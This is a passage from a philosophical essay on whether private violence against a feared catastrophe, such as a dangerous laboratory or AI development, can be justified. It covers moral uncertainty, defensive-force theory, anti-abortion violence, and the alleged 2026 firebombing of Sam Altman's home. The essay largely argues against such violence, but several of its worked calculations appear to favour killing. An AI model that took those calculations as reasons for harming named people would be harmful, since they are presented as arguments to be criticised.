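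Bostrom and colleagues, who raised Ellsberg's case themselves, reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported him. The choice of electorate also matters in Tubman's case, since a vote that included enslaved people would have gone very differently from one among their owners. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done more good than harm in periods when people were far too obedient, but say that this is consistent with trying to lift it now. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers exposed and so were not judging the common good.

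These replies don't remove the objection, but the examples give little support to violence. Galileo published, Ellsberg leaked, and Schindler and Tubman rescued people. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 are a better example for a defender of violence. A rule of obeying the law would have forbidden the attempt, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that their own rule can require deference to biased institutions. The unilateralist's curse therefore gives people a reason to distrust their own judgment, but that reason weakens as the institutions get worse.

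### When equally informed people disagree

Suppose Ruth's friend Omar has read the same reports, fears a pandemic as much as she does and has been right about as often. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. Ruth thinks an attack has a 0.6 chance of helping, while Omar puts it at 0.4. In a standard example, two diners add up a bill in their heads and get different totals. Each should become less confident, since either could have made the mistake. If Ruth and Omar settle on 0.5, she no longer has a case for the attack.

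Some philosophers, including Thomas Kelly, think that someone who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep her view. Even if they are right, Ruth can't assume that she has weighed it correctly. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree about a probability. So if Ruth and Omar still disagree after a full discussion, either they started with different beliefs or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

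MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, cite research in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and most experts did no better. They argue that people are probably overconfident about ethics too, because it is a difficult subject on which thoughtful people disagree.

Doubt can weaken a movement. In *The Virtue of Moral Uncertainty*, an animal activist credits the movement's moral clarity with ending a long depression, but also blames it for feuds that later split activist groups. The essay recommends keeping enough conviction to stay motivated and enough doubt to work with others. Similarly, Ruth can stay confident that the research is dangerous, which is enough reason to campaign, while doubting that an attack would make it safer.

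### Acts that nobody can undo

The curse is worse when an act is irreversible. Ruth can retract a false claim, but she can't bring back someone she has killed. Even a reversible mistake may take a lot of effort to undo, or go unnoticed until the damage has spread.

Waiting to learn more is also more valuable when an act can't be undone. The earlier attack had a 0.6 chance of saving 8,000 lives and an expected saving of 1,600. If Ruth could find out whether it would work or backfire by investigating for a year, and the delay reduced the benefit by a tenth, she would have a 0.6 chance of saving 7,200 lives. Otherwise she would do nothing, so the expected saving would be 4,320. Waiting would therefore be much better than acting now, even though she thinks the attack would probably help.

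She would learn less than that from a real investigation, and a pandemic is irreversible too. If the accident were going to happen tomorrow, she would gain nothing by waiting. The argument for waiting therefore depends on how soon the catastrophe is likely and whether there is anything left to find out. It supports delay rather than permanent refusal, because the investigation might turn up reasons to attack.

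### Choosing between moral theories

Philosophers describe both moral and factual uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Under one proposal, called "my favourite theory", a person should follow the moral theory in which she has the highest credence, so someone who is 90 per cent confident in a theory that forbids killing should not kill.

The rule of following one's favourite moral theory is simple, but MacAskill and colleagues find serious faults in it. Someone evenly divided between a radical anti-abortion view and a pro-choice view could sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday, punish himself for it on Thursday, and follow the rule both times. Defenders have amended the rule to prevent this. A harder problem is how to count theories. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which tells her to kill one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a view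 that forbids it. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 0.3, the view that forbids killing becomes her favourite. The rule now forbids the killing, although she is no less confident that it is right.

The "my favourite theory" rule also ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug for two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would restore the human to half of full health or the chimpanzee to full health. If she splits it, both would recover to slightly less than half. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as the human's and that it doesn't matter at all. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, but any other choice would be very wrong on one of them. Splitting therefore seems sensible, but the rule would never recommend it.

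MacAskill and colleagues instead defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for it. Ruth multiplies each theory's score for the option by her credence in that theory and adds the results, just as she would when uncertain about facts. One reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike is that a person may not know which kind she has. Someone who wonders whether a chicken counts as a person may be unsure what chickens can experience or what makes something a person, and it would be strange if whether she should eat chicken depended on which of these she was unsure about.

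### Fanaticism

Suppose that Ruth has a credence of 0.9 in a theory that scores the attack at −100 because it kills someone. She has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that only counts lives and scores it at +1,600. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of the attack is

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1,600 = +70.

She should therefore attack, even though she is 90 per cent sure that attacking is wrong. The same would be true if her credence in the theory that counts lives were anything above about 6 per cent. If that theory's score were a thousand times higher, a credence of one in ten thousand would be enough.

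A theory that Ruth almost entirely rejects can still determine her decision if the stakes are enormous under that theory. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. Her decision also depends on the facts. If the attack has only a 0.4 chance of helping, its score is −1,600 under the theory that counts lives, and both theories weigh against it.

Fanaticism can also favour restraint. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is almost certain that he should, but he has a small credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Multiplying infinity by even a tiny credence gives infinity, so by this calculation he must let the ten people die. If he also has some credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, the calculation gives no answer.

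MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts causes the same problem, as in Pascal's wager, and they expect one solution to work for both. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats the problem as a reason to abandon maximization and combines theories using methods from the study of social welfare. It is hard to see how Ruth could rely on the +70 figure while the problem is unsolved, since she would be killing someone because of a feature of the method that even its defenders consider a difficulty.

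### Comparing values across theories

The +70 figure also depends on 100 points meaning the same on both theories. The theory that counts lives has a natural unit, a life, but the theory that forbids killing may not include a way to weigh a killing against a number of lives.

MacAskill and colleagues show how much this matters with a view that rejects the distinction between killing and letting die. Suppose that under ordinary morality, killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. Someone who drops the distinction might conclude either that letting people die is much worse than she had thought, or that killing is much less bad.

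| | Ordinary morality | Letting die is as bad as killing | Killing is only as bad as letting die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Let one person die | −1 | −1,000 | −1 |

The two revised theories agree about what to do in every case, but they use different scales. The first holds that letting die is as bad as killing, and the second that killing is only as bad as letting die. Suppose Ruth could kill one person to save five, and has a credence of 0.7 in ordinary morality and 0.3 in one of the revised theories. Under ordinary morality, killing is 995 points worse than letting the five die. Under the first revised theory, killing is 4,000 points better, and the total weighted by her credences favours it by about 500. Under the second, killing is only 4 points better, and the weighted total opposes it by about 700. Her decision depends entirely on the scale, and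 she could not learn which scale to use from any fact about laboratories.

For theories that have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose adjusting the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. No theory can then gain influence just because its numbers are bigger. If Ruth adjusts the scores across her two options alone, the attack scores −1 and restraint +1 under the theory that forbids killing, and the scores are reversed under the theory that counts lives. Restraint then has the higher expected score, because her credence in the theory that forbids killing is 0.9. If she adjusted the scores across every choice she might ever face, however, this choice could still have unusually high stakes under one theory, and the attack might score higher.

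### Letting theories bargain

Another repair treats the theories as negotiators. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use a standard solution from bargaining theory. For each option, they take each theory's gain over a failure to agree, raise it to the power of the person's credence in that theory, and multiply the results. The best option has the highest product. Suppose two equally credible theories each score their favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7, and failure to agree is worth 0 to both. The compromise wins with a product of 0.7, because each favourite has a product of 0. The method needs no common scale, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten would not change the winner.

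Bargaining works less well when no compromise is available. Suppose Ruth can only attack or refrain. If failure to agree means the worst result for each theory, the solution is a lottery in which each theory's preferred option has a probability equal to her credence in that theory, so she would attack with a probability of 10 per cent. If failure to agree means doing nothing, the theory that forbids killing can veto the attack, and she refrains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that it is unclear how to choose what failure to agree should mean, and they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The choice is crucial for Ruth because treating inaction as the default already assumes that it needs less justification than violence.

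Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, are more optimistic. In one of their cases, a person could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man called George in front of it. She has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires her to push him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. They think she should not push him, and that their version of bargaining avoids both fanaticism and comparisons across theories. Their judgment about George is plausible, but saving two people is a modest benefit, and the case for violence depends on much larger ones.

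### Does moral uncertainty favour restraint?

The argument that uncertainty is a reason not to act alone starts from a comparison with driving. If Julia drives fast around a blind corner, she will probably hit nobody, but she should slow down because she would lose only a little time and might otherwise injure someone badly. Similarly, if Ruth isn't sure whether killing for her cause is permissible, she can avoid the risk of a terrible wrong by not killing anyone.

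The comparison fails if restraint could also be a terrible wrong. Being careful takes Julia a few minutes, but Ruth might let thousands of people die by holding back. On a theory that treats letting people die as being as bad as killing them, refusing to act could be worse than acting. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about abortion and eating meat, where writers had claimed that moral uncertainty clearly favoured caution. Once they included theories on which the cautious choice also has serious moral drawbacks, the answer depended on how likely each theory was.

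However, Ruth can usually campaign peacefully instead, a third option that resembles Susan's decision to split the dose. The theory that forbids killing permits this, so the campaign scores at least 0 on that theory. On the theory that counts lives, its score is the number of lives it saves. If the campaign would save 1,000 lives in expectation, its expected choiceworthiness is at least 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is higher than the attack's 70. Any campaign that would save more than 700 lives is better than an attack that would save 1,600. So even the method that seemed to favor violence will often favor peaceful action, provided that it has a reasonable chance of success.

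If every peaceful option has failed, Ruth must choose between attacking and doing nothing. On her figures, maximizing expected choiceworthiness favours restraint only if she is more than about 94 per cent confident in the theory that forbids the killing. MacAskill and colleagues think people may be highly confident that killing an innocent adult is wrong, since nearly everyone agrees that it is when other things are equal. But Ruth believes a billion lives are at stake, and people agree much less about killing in that situation.

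## When may private persons use force against a grave wrong?

Ruth counts the laboratory director as one life in her calculation, the same as a stranger. Most people think that what he has done could matter too. If a man attacks a child, a passer-by may hurt him to stop the attack, but may not hurt a bystander. Philosophers say the attacker is liable to defensive force, meaning that he has lost his right against it through his own conduct. Ruth could therefore agree that nobody may kill the innocent but argue that the director is not innocent.

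### The conditions of defensive force

The rules for defending a stranger are almost the same as those for defending oneself. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (2015), the philosopher Jason Brennan cites a legal textbook on the subject. A person may use reasonable force if she reasonably believes that someone else is in immediate danger of unlawful injury and that force is necessary to prevent it. Philosophers usually discuss six conditions:

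1. Somebody poses a threat of wrongful harm.
2. The person whom the defender harms is liable.
3. No gentler means would work as well (necessity).
4. The harm done is not excessive compared with the harm prevented (proportionality).
5. The threat is imminent.
6. The force has a reasonable prospect of success.

Much of the disagreement concerns liability. The philosopher Jeff McMahan bases it on responsibility, not blame. In one example, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he chose an activity that he knew could kill someone. On this account, a person with no responsibility for the threat isn't liable, which makes some common judgements hard to explain. Kershnar (2021), in *The Strong Pro-Life Position Is Committed to the Nazi-Worker Analogy*, repeats a standard case in which an insane man attacks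 a woman with a knife in an elevator. It seems permissible for her to kill him, although he isn't responsible for his actions. Helen Frowe, another philosopher, also ties liability to responsibility, but she thinks people may defend themselves against some attackers who aren't liable.

McMahan and Frowe also disagree about people who contribute to a wrong from a distance. McMahan thinks that most civilians who support an unjust war contribute too little to be liable to lethal force, while Frowe thinks that many of them could be. Ruth could easily abuse Frowe's wider standard, because a laboratory depends on cleaners, suppliers and taxpayers as well as a director.

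McMahan and Frowe also differ about necessity. McMahan holds that nobody is liable to unnecessary harm, so if Ruth injures the director when a complaint to an inspector would have worked, she violates his rights. Frowe treats necessity as a condition separate from liability, so the director might be liable to the injury even though Ruth would be wrong to inflict it.

Proportionality is hard to measure. In *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, Hereth (2019) imagines a 20-year-old driver who, through no fault of his own, will kill an 80-year-old pedestrian unless she kills him. Both would otherwise live to 100, so she would destroy 80 years of life to keep 20. Kerah Gordon-Solmon accepts that she may not kill him, but thinks she would be allowed to if he were to blame for the threat. If so, proportionality involves more than comparing harms. A defender must also count harm to bystanders and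 to society, such as reprisals, and this harm can make an attack disproportionate even when its target is fully liable.

Brennan rejects a literal reading of imminence. When a kidnapper plans to murder his prisoner in six days, a rescuer may kill him today if that is the only way to free the prisoner. In *On anti-abortion violence*, Williams (2022) describes a woman who knows her husband will eventually kill her or her child, and who can neither leave nor get protection. A rule that made her wait for the attack might get her killed. These cases suggest that imminence matters mainly as evidence of necessity, because a distant threat usually leaves time for a less violent response.

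Requiring a reasonable prospect of success also gives the wrong answer for some victims. Daniel Statman points out that it would forbid a woman to fight back against a rapist she knows she can't stop, and Frowe agrees that no plausible theory would forbid this. Statman explains that she can still defend her honour by resisting. Suzanne Uniacke proposes a weaker condition, that force must have some prospect of working, though a low one may be enough. These arguments do little to justify an attack by Ruth on a laboratory. The rapist is certainly attacking his victim, and her resistance harms only him, whereas a failed attack on a laboratory might harm people who threatened nobody and make a pandemic more likely.

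Even if Ruth is right that the research could start a pandemic, the director is only imposing a risk. McMahan's driver also imposes a risk whenever he sets out, but few people think a pedestrian may attack him at his front door. Ruth would reply that she must act before a virus escapes, because afterwards it will be too late. This is a fair objection to a strict rule of imminence, but acting early makes the other conditions harder to meet. The earlier she acts, the more ways remain to prevent an accident peacefully, and the less certain it is that one would have happened. The legal rule also requires her belief to be reasonable. A passer-by who sees a knife has good evidence of an attack. Ruth is relying on a forecast, and she habitually excuses what she does in response to it.

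### Who has the authority to use force?

Even if an attack met all six conditions, Ruth might not be the right person to carry it out. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that a just war needs a sovereign's authority as well as a just cause and a right intention. He argued that private people may not start wars, since they can take their grievances to a superior's court. He allowed them to use force to save their own lives, but thought that only those with public authority may intend to kill.

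Some opponents of abortion make a similar demand. *Bomb Discovered at Abortion Clinic*, from the Christian ministry Stand to Reason, argues that God has given only government the power to punish wrongdoers, so a citizen who kills an abortion doctor commits murder. This argument rules out private punishment, but it doesn't cover someone who acts only to prevent a killing. Aquinas's reason is also limited, since it applies only when a court will hear the complaint.

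John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) permits people to defend themselves when the law can't act in time, and to resist rulers who attack the rights that government exists to protect. Locke thought that without a government everyone would have to enforce natural law herself, and that this would go badly because people are biased judges in their own cases. They therefore hand the power to punish to the community. But when the people are in dispute with their rulers, no judge on earth can settle it, so they can only "appeal to heaven", Locke's phrase for taking up arms.

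Locke didn't expect this right to cause constant rebellion. He thought people put up with a great deal before they resist, and that a few aggrieved individuals can't overturn a government when most people don't share their grievance. Ruth would find little support in his account. Her government may be careless about laboratories, but it has not turned against its people, and most of them don't believe it has.

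Some present-day philosophers reject the requirement of a sovereign's authority. Cécile Fabre argues that the right to wage a just war comes from individuals' rights to defend themselves, which they don't lose by lacking a state. Uwe Steinhoff argues that individuals can themselves have the authority to fight. Their view is most convincing for stateless people under attack, whom the traditional rule would leave with no right to resist. But a person can have a right to use defensive force without being a good judge of when its conditions are met. If Fabre and Steinhoff are right, Ruth doesn't need a sovereign's permission. Her target must still be morally liable to attack, and she must have no peaceful alternative, but nobody has checked her judgement on either point.

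In his later book *When All Else Fails*, Brennan argues that if it would be right to use defensive force against a private person committing some wrong, it would be equally right to use it against a government agent committing the same wrong. Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), argues that people sometimes have a duty to break the law. The usual reasons for obeying it, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also be reasons to disobey, and she doesn't think disobedience must always be open or non-violent. Much of what she defends, such as sheltering migrants, involves no attack on anyone. In Ruth's case, these arguments mean that the director can't defend his research merely by pointing out that it is legal, but Ruth would still have to show that it is the kind of wrong that permits force.

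### Anti-abortion violence

Philosophers have tested these conditions most closely on anti-abortion violence. Many people believe that abortion kills innocent persons on a vast scale, but almost nobody thinks violence is a permissible response. In a 2015 poll cited by Williams, 3 per cent of Americans said that using violence to prevent abortions can be justified, and 89 per cent said it cannot.

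Brennan does not think abortion is murder, but he asks what would follow if it were. He imagines a centre that kills children whose mothers bring them there, and a government that refuses to close it. Batman destroys the centre and threatens to kill anyone who goes on killing children, if nothing gentler will stop them. Brennan finds this heroic. He considers seven objections, including that Batman is a vigilante, that the killers mean well and that the government might retaliate by doing something worse. He dismisses them as implausible or as versions of the necessity condition. He dismisses retaliation too quickly, because it bears on proportionality. If saving ten children led to a hundred deaths, the attack could be wrong even though nothing gentler would have saved the ten.

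Williams criticizes a view he calls restrictivism, which holds that a fetus is a person from conception and that abortion is wrong except in rare cases. He imagines lightly guarded death camps where doctors kill sedated, unwanted young children, and where every peaceful attempt to stop the killing has failed. Hardly anyone would deny that a resistance movement could use force, within the usual limits, to save the children. If fetuses are persons, the same reasoning seems to apply to abortion. It even seems to permit force against pregnant women, which nearly all opponents of abortion would find abhorrent. There were 205,295 abortions in England and Wales in 2018, and about 862,000 in the United States in 2017. McMahan had already argued that, if fetuses were persons, his account of liability would permit force against abortion doctors. Williams thinks similar conclusions follow on any plausible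 account.

Restrictivists have tried to avoid this result by adding conditions, but Williams argues that each either forbids too much or fails to rule out the violence. Some say that a defender may foresee harm but must not intend it. But if someone who kills a murderer can count as intending only to save the victim, so can someone who kills to defend a fetus. A ban on planned or preventive force would forbid a woman from using such force against a husband who is going to kill her. A ban on breaking the law while political channels remain open would forbid using illegal force against death camps, even if the victims were adults who could vote but were always outvoted. It would also fail to rule out anti-abortion violence if a government that opposed abortion authorized it.

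Restrictivists also say that violence would be futile or would turn the public against them. John Finnis, an opponent of abortion, wrote that the only good reason he could see against violence in present circumstances was that it would start a war without enough prospect of winning. Williams admits that isolated attacks often prevent no abortions, because other clinics take the patients. But he thinks futility is the wrong kind of reason, since few people horrified by an attack on a clinic are horrified because it won't work. He is right, and this matters for judging a theory of abortion, but it matters less for deciding what to do, because an activist who knows that violence would fail already has enough reason not to use it.

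Williams concludes that restrictivists would have to adopt a strict pacifism to reject the violence in all circumstances. This pacifism would forbid states as well as individuals from doing even non-lethal harm to prevent a far greater evil.

Williams makes a similar charge against many defenders of abortion rights. Anyone who thinks that a fetus becomes a person before birth, and that some later abortions are unjustified, seems to accept that those abortions unjustly kill a person. Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion suggests a possible response. In her example, you wake up attached to a sick violinist who needs the use of your body for nine months, and she argues that you may disconnect yourself even though he will die. If abortion resembles refusing aid, an unjustified abortion might be only a wrongful failure to save, which others may not prevent by seriously harming anyone. Williams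 replies that serious harm is sometimes permissible to prevent such a failure. If a guardian let a child drown to avoid looking after him, a bystander would be permitted to seriously harm the guardian to save the child.

This part of Williams's argument is less secure, because it depends on how much force people may use to make others give aid. His own solution would be to treat the death of a fetus as too small a harm to add up across many cases. But that might make it hard to explain why people may use serious force to defend a newborn baby.

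Hershenov and Reed (2021) defend opponents of abortion by comparing abortion to letting die. Drawing on the philosopher Frances Kamm, they argue that it is wrong to kill people who kill to avoid giving life-saving aid. In *Kingma and Woollard* (University at Buffalo, 2026), they again stress that the fetus depends on the pregnant woman's aid, whereas the victim in a standard case of harming someone does not depend on the agent's aid.

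Kershnar objects that a partial justification does not protect a killer from defensive force. He imagines vigilantes who kill rapists and violent criminals whom the courts have freed on technicalities. Even if the criminals' past wrongs give the vigilantes some justification, he argues, a defender may use lethal force to save the criminals. In the same discussion, Hershenov describes a man and a newborn baby whom a storm has thrown onto a collapsing roof. If the man stays under the baby, he will suffer discomfort like that of pregnancy. If he rolls partly aside, the baby will fall to its death, and if he rolls all the way over, he will land on the baby and kill it. Hershenov thinks that rolling all the way over is slightly worse than rolling partly aside, but he is reluctant to use much more force to prevent it.

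Comparing abortion to letting die may reduce the force that restrictivism permits, but it doesn't eliminate it. Reed accepts that opponents of abortion might use some force short of killing, for example to prevent illegal abortions. But the more abortion resembles letting die, the harder it is for them to maintain that it is as wrong as other killings of innocent people.

In *Against Anti-Abortion Violence*, Simkulet (2024) argues that the death camps are a poor analogy for abortion clinics because pregnancy involves medical risk and a heavy burden on a woman's body, whereas the children in the camps don't need the use of anyone's body. He adds that opponents of abortion can't claim to have tried every peaceful means unless they have offered to pay for women's medical care and compensate them for unwanted pregnancies. This objection is good because the offers would hurt nobody and might prevent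 many abortions, but it wouldn't rule out violence if the offers failed. His point about burdens also won't persuade restrictivists, who believe that the burdens usually don't justify abortion. Simkulet advises them to hold that abortion is usually immoral but should usually be legal. Taking this advice would weaken their case for violence, but only because they would have to give up restrictivism.

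Andrade argues in *The immorality of bombing abortion clinics* (2024) that abortion is not murder. If it were, the principles of just war would permit activists to attack clinics, and they may not attack clinics. The argument is valid, but Hershenov and Reed would reject the first premise, and a militant would reject the second. People may also be confident that the attacks are wrong partly because they already doubt that a fetus is a person, in which case the argument gives them little new reason to doubt it. Hereth draws a parallel with slavery. If slaves had rights, then others could use force against a great many slaveholders, but that was no reason to deny that slaves had rights.

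In the main example from Hereth, who is willing to accept pacifism, a zoo tells Nour, a 17-year-old worker, to kill some healthy pigs to save money, and activists can save the pigs only by killing her. If pigs have rights comparable to those of human beings, the usual conditions for defensive force seem to permit killing her, although most people would find it appalling. Nour's sincere belief that she is doing nothing wrong doesn't explain why killing her seems wrong, since defensive force would still be permissible against a kidnapper who sincerely believed that nobody else was real. A ban on vigilantes doesn't explain it either, because killing Nour would seem just as wrong if Canadian police did it during a war for animal rights.

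Hereth therefore denies that wrongdoers ever become liable to harm, and gives two reasons for preferring this view to accepting the violence. First, when we are unsure, we should assume that people keep their rights. Second, wrongly killing someone, as a mistaken militant does, is harder to justify than wrongly letting someone die, as a mistaken pacifist does. This appeal to caution, like the one based on Julia's driving, is weaker when restraint might let thousands of people die. Hereth's pacifism also protects a murderer as fully as it protects Nour. Hereth acknowledges that it is unclear whether a pacifist could support arrest and imprisonment. If not, a pacifist couldn't support enforcing a law against Ruth's laboratory either.

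The dispute in Ruth's case is over whether the research will cause a billion deaths, which everyone agrees would be a catastrophe. In the abortion debate, by contrast, people on both sides largely agree about what happens in a clinic and disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Simkulet points out that someone who attacks a hospital because she mistakes it for a death camp kills innocent people, which is the very thing she opposes. Ruth would make that mistake if her forecast were wrong, even if she were right about every moral question.

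### Lawful force and private violence

Locke's concern about private judgement also arises in an argument Yudkowsky made in 2026, after the alleged attack on Altman's home. Yudkowsky expects AI far more capable than people to kill everyone, and wants states to ban its development. Some critics said that anyone who believes this must favour violence. He replied that in a well-run state, lawful force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, so someone who pays her taxes can expect that nobody will shoot her over them. Private violence, he argued, can come from anyone, and its victims may have had no way to avoid it.

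Predictable force can still be unjust, and Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise. A law might take two-thirds of a peasant's harvest, but the peasant is at least better off for knowing how to stay safe. The ban Yudkowsky wants would work by being equally predictable. States would announce what nobody may build and enforce the rule everywhere, and they would seldom need to use force if people believed them. A private attacker couldn't achieve this, because other companies would keep building.

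Suppose the government banned the research that Ruth fears. The director could read the law, stop the experiments and go home safely. If Ruth attacked him instead, he would have had no rule to follow to avoid the attack. Even if she published her demands and he met them, another activist might attack him over something else, and twenty activists could make demands that contradict each other.

Readers objected that states can be lawless too. One argued that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms the king was violating, not because it was already part of the state. The same reader noted that modern states often make exceptions to their own rules, for instance through prosecutors' discretion. Another asked what people should do when legal authorities refuse to act.

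State force can be unpredictable, and private force can be predictable without being legitimate. A protection racket, for example, may tell shopkeepers exactly what to pay and leave them alone if they pay it. Yudkowsky was describing states that work well, so the objection doesn't refute him, but his distinction offers little guidance to people whose government kills arbitrarily. They have no judge to appeal to, and Locke allowed resistance in that situation. Ruth's government has only declined to pass a law she wants, and she can keep campaigning for it.

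## Does rejecting violence show that activists do not believe their claims?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics think he can't sincerely expect AI to kill everyone and also condemn private violence against the people building it. They repeated the accusation in April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

### The attack and the criminal case

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw an incendiary device at Altman's San Francisco property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to a gate. At about 5 a.m., he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. He was allegedly carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and stated that he had killed or tried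 to kill Altman.

State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His lawyer had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No jury had heard the case by then, and the charges are allegations.

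Some commentators called Moreno-Gama an activist of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. It said he had joined its public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Fortune (2026) quoted a December 2025 post linked to him, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could equally have come from someone planning peaceful action, such as a petition.

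Two other details remain uncertain. PauseAI said the attacker acted alone, but in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel and were considering whether she had helped him (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Some reports described a shooting near Altman's home two days after the fire as a second attack, but OpenAI said it was unrelated, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

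### The consistency challenge

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected versions of the critics' charge from social media. One poster found it incoherent to say both that Altman will cause human extinction and that "no one must prevent him by force". Others said activists were cowards or believed in nothing.

The charge is harder to dismiss when framed as an argument about self-defence. Suppose an activist believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone, including her own children. Nearly everyone accepts that a person may use force to stop a killer if nothing else will, even if the killer means well. Governments have heard the warnings and have not stopped the companies. So if the activist is right about the danger, attacking the companies looks like defending herself and everyone else. If she still condemns such an attack, either she doesn't believe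 her own warning or she objects only because violence would be bad tactics for now. Opponents of abortion face a similar challenge.

The critics' accusations of cowardice, tactical restraint, and insincerity are inconsistent. A coward believes in the danger but is too frightened to act on it, and someone who holds back for tactical reasons believes in it too. Only the accusation of insincerity implies that the activist doubts her own claims, and her restraint is very weak evidence of that.

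Suppose Omar thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new volunteer in Ruth's campaign really believes in the pandemic. Suppose also that one sincere believer in a thousand turns violent, and that no insincere one does. If the volunteer stays peaceful, Omar should lower his estimate to 49.97 per cent. Restraint would be good evidence of insincerity only if most sincere believers became violent, and frightened people usually don't. Yudkowsky points out that people in 1945 who expected a nuclear war didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it. Peaceful acts that involve personal sacrifice, such as Callender's hunger strike, are much better evidence of sincerity.

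In the Altman case, the document's author appears to accept the critics' test. According to Villalobos, the author wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". An attack might show that he was sincere, but it couldn't show that the forecast was correct or that the attack would help. If the defence is right about psychosis, it also may not show what he would have believed when well.

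### Would stopping one builder avert the danger?

Yudkowsky's main reply is that violence wouldn't prevent extinction, because the people and companies building AI are replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, he argues, Google would find someone else to run it. If Google's founders ended all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. If one scientist died, another would make a different discovery a few months later.

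This matters more for AI than for many other causes. A campaigner who stops one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, even if every other station stays open. But if superintelligent AI would kill everyone, stopping 5 per cent of the research would make everyone die slightly later rather than save 5 per cent of the people. Yudkowsky thinks the delay would be even shorter than 5 per cent, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. He therefore wants a ban that applies in every country.

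He compares violence against AI developers to killing puppies because your child has cancer. However certain you are of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't cure her. One reader objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman has some influence on how AI develops, which is what a person tempted by violence is thinking about. The reader suggested a closer comparison to someone who kills smokers to prevent a cancer from returning. That would be just as useless, but it is easier to see how a desperate person could make the mistake.

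The replaceability argument is also incomplete, because an attack could still delay extinction-level AI by a few months. Suppose that delay lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. By the arithmetic that tempted Ruth, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Another reader similarly argued that showing violence is worse than peaceful methods does not show that it achieves nothing. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the benefit is small, but when the stakes are enormous, even a small benefit can seem enough to justify violence.

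The comparison with ordinary self-defence is weaker when the person attacked would be replaced. Killing a lone gunman saves his victims, but if another gunman would immediately take his place, killing the first protects nobody, even if he is fully to blame. AI researchers sometimes excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it if they quit. Yudkowsky accepts that someone else would, but leaves open whether this excuses them. An activist can therefore blame a researcher for joining a dangerous project and still think that force against that researcher would have no defensive purpose.

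### Violence and the cooperation a ban would need

The gap matters less if violence also undermines the only solution that could work. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would put the chips used for the largest AI systems in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. The United States and China would both have to want it, and so would many undecided voters and officials. He argues that private violence frightens and offends these people, and that they are right to be frightened.

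A small example came in the days after the attack. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that she was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but when she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebombing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

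Even a slight loss of cooperation could outweigh the delay. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and an attack makes the treaty less likely by one in ten thousand. The expected cost is

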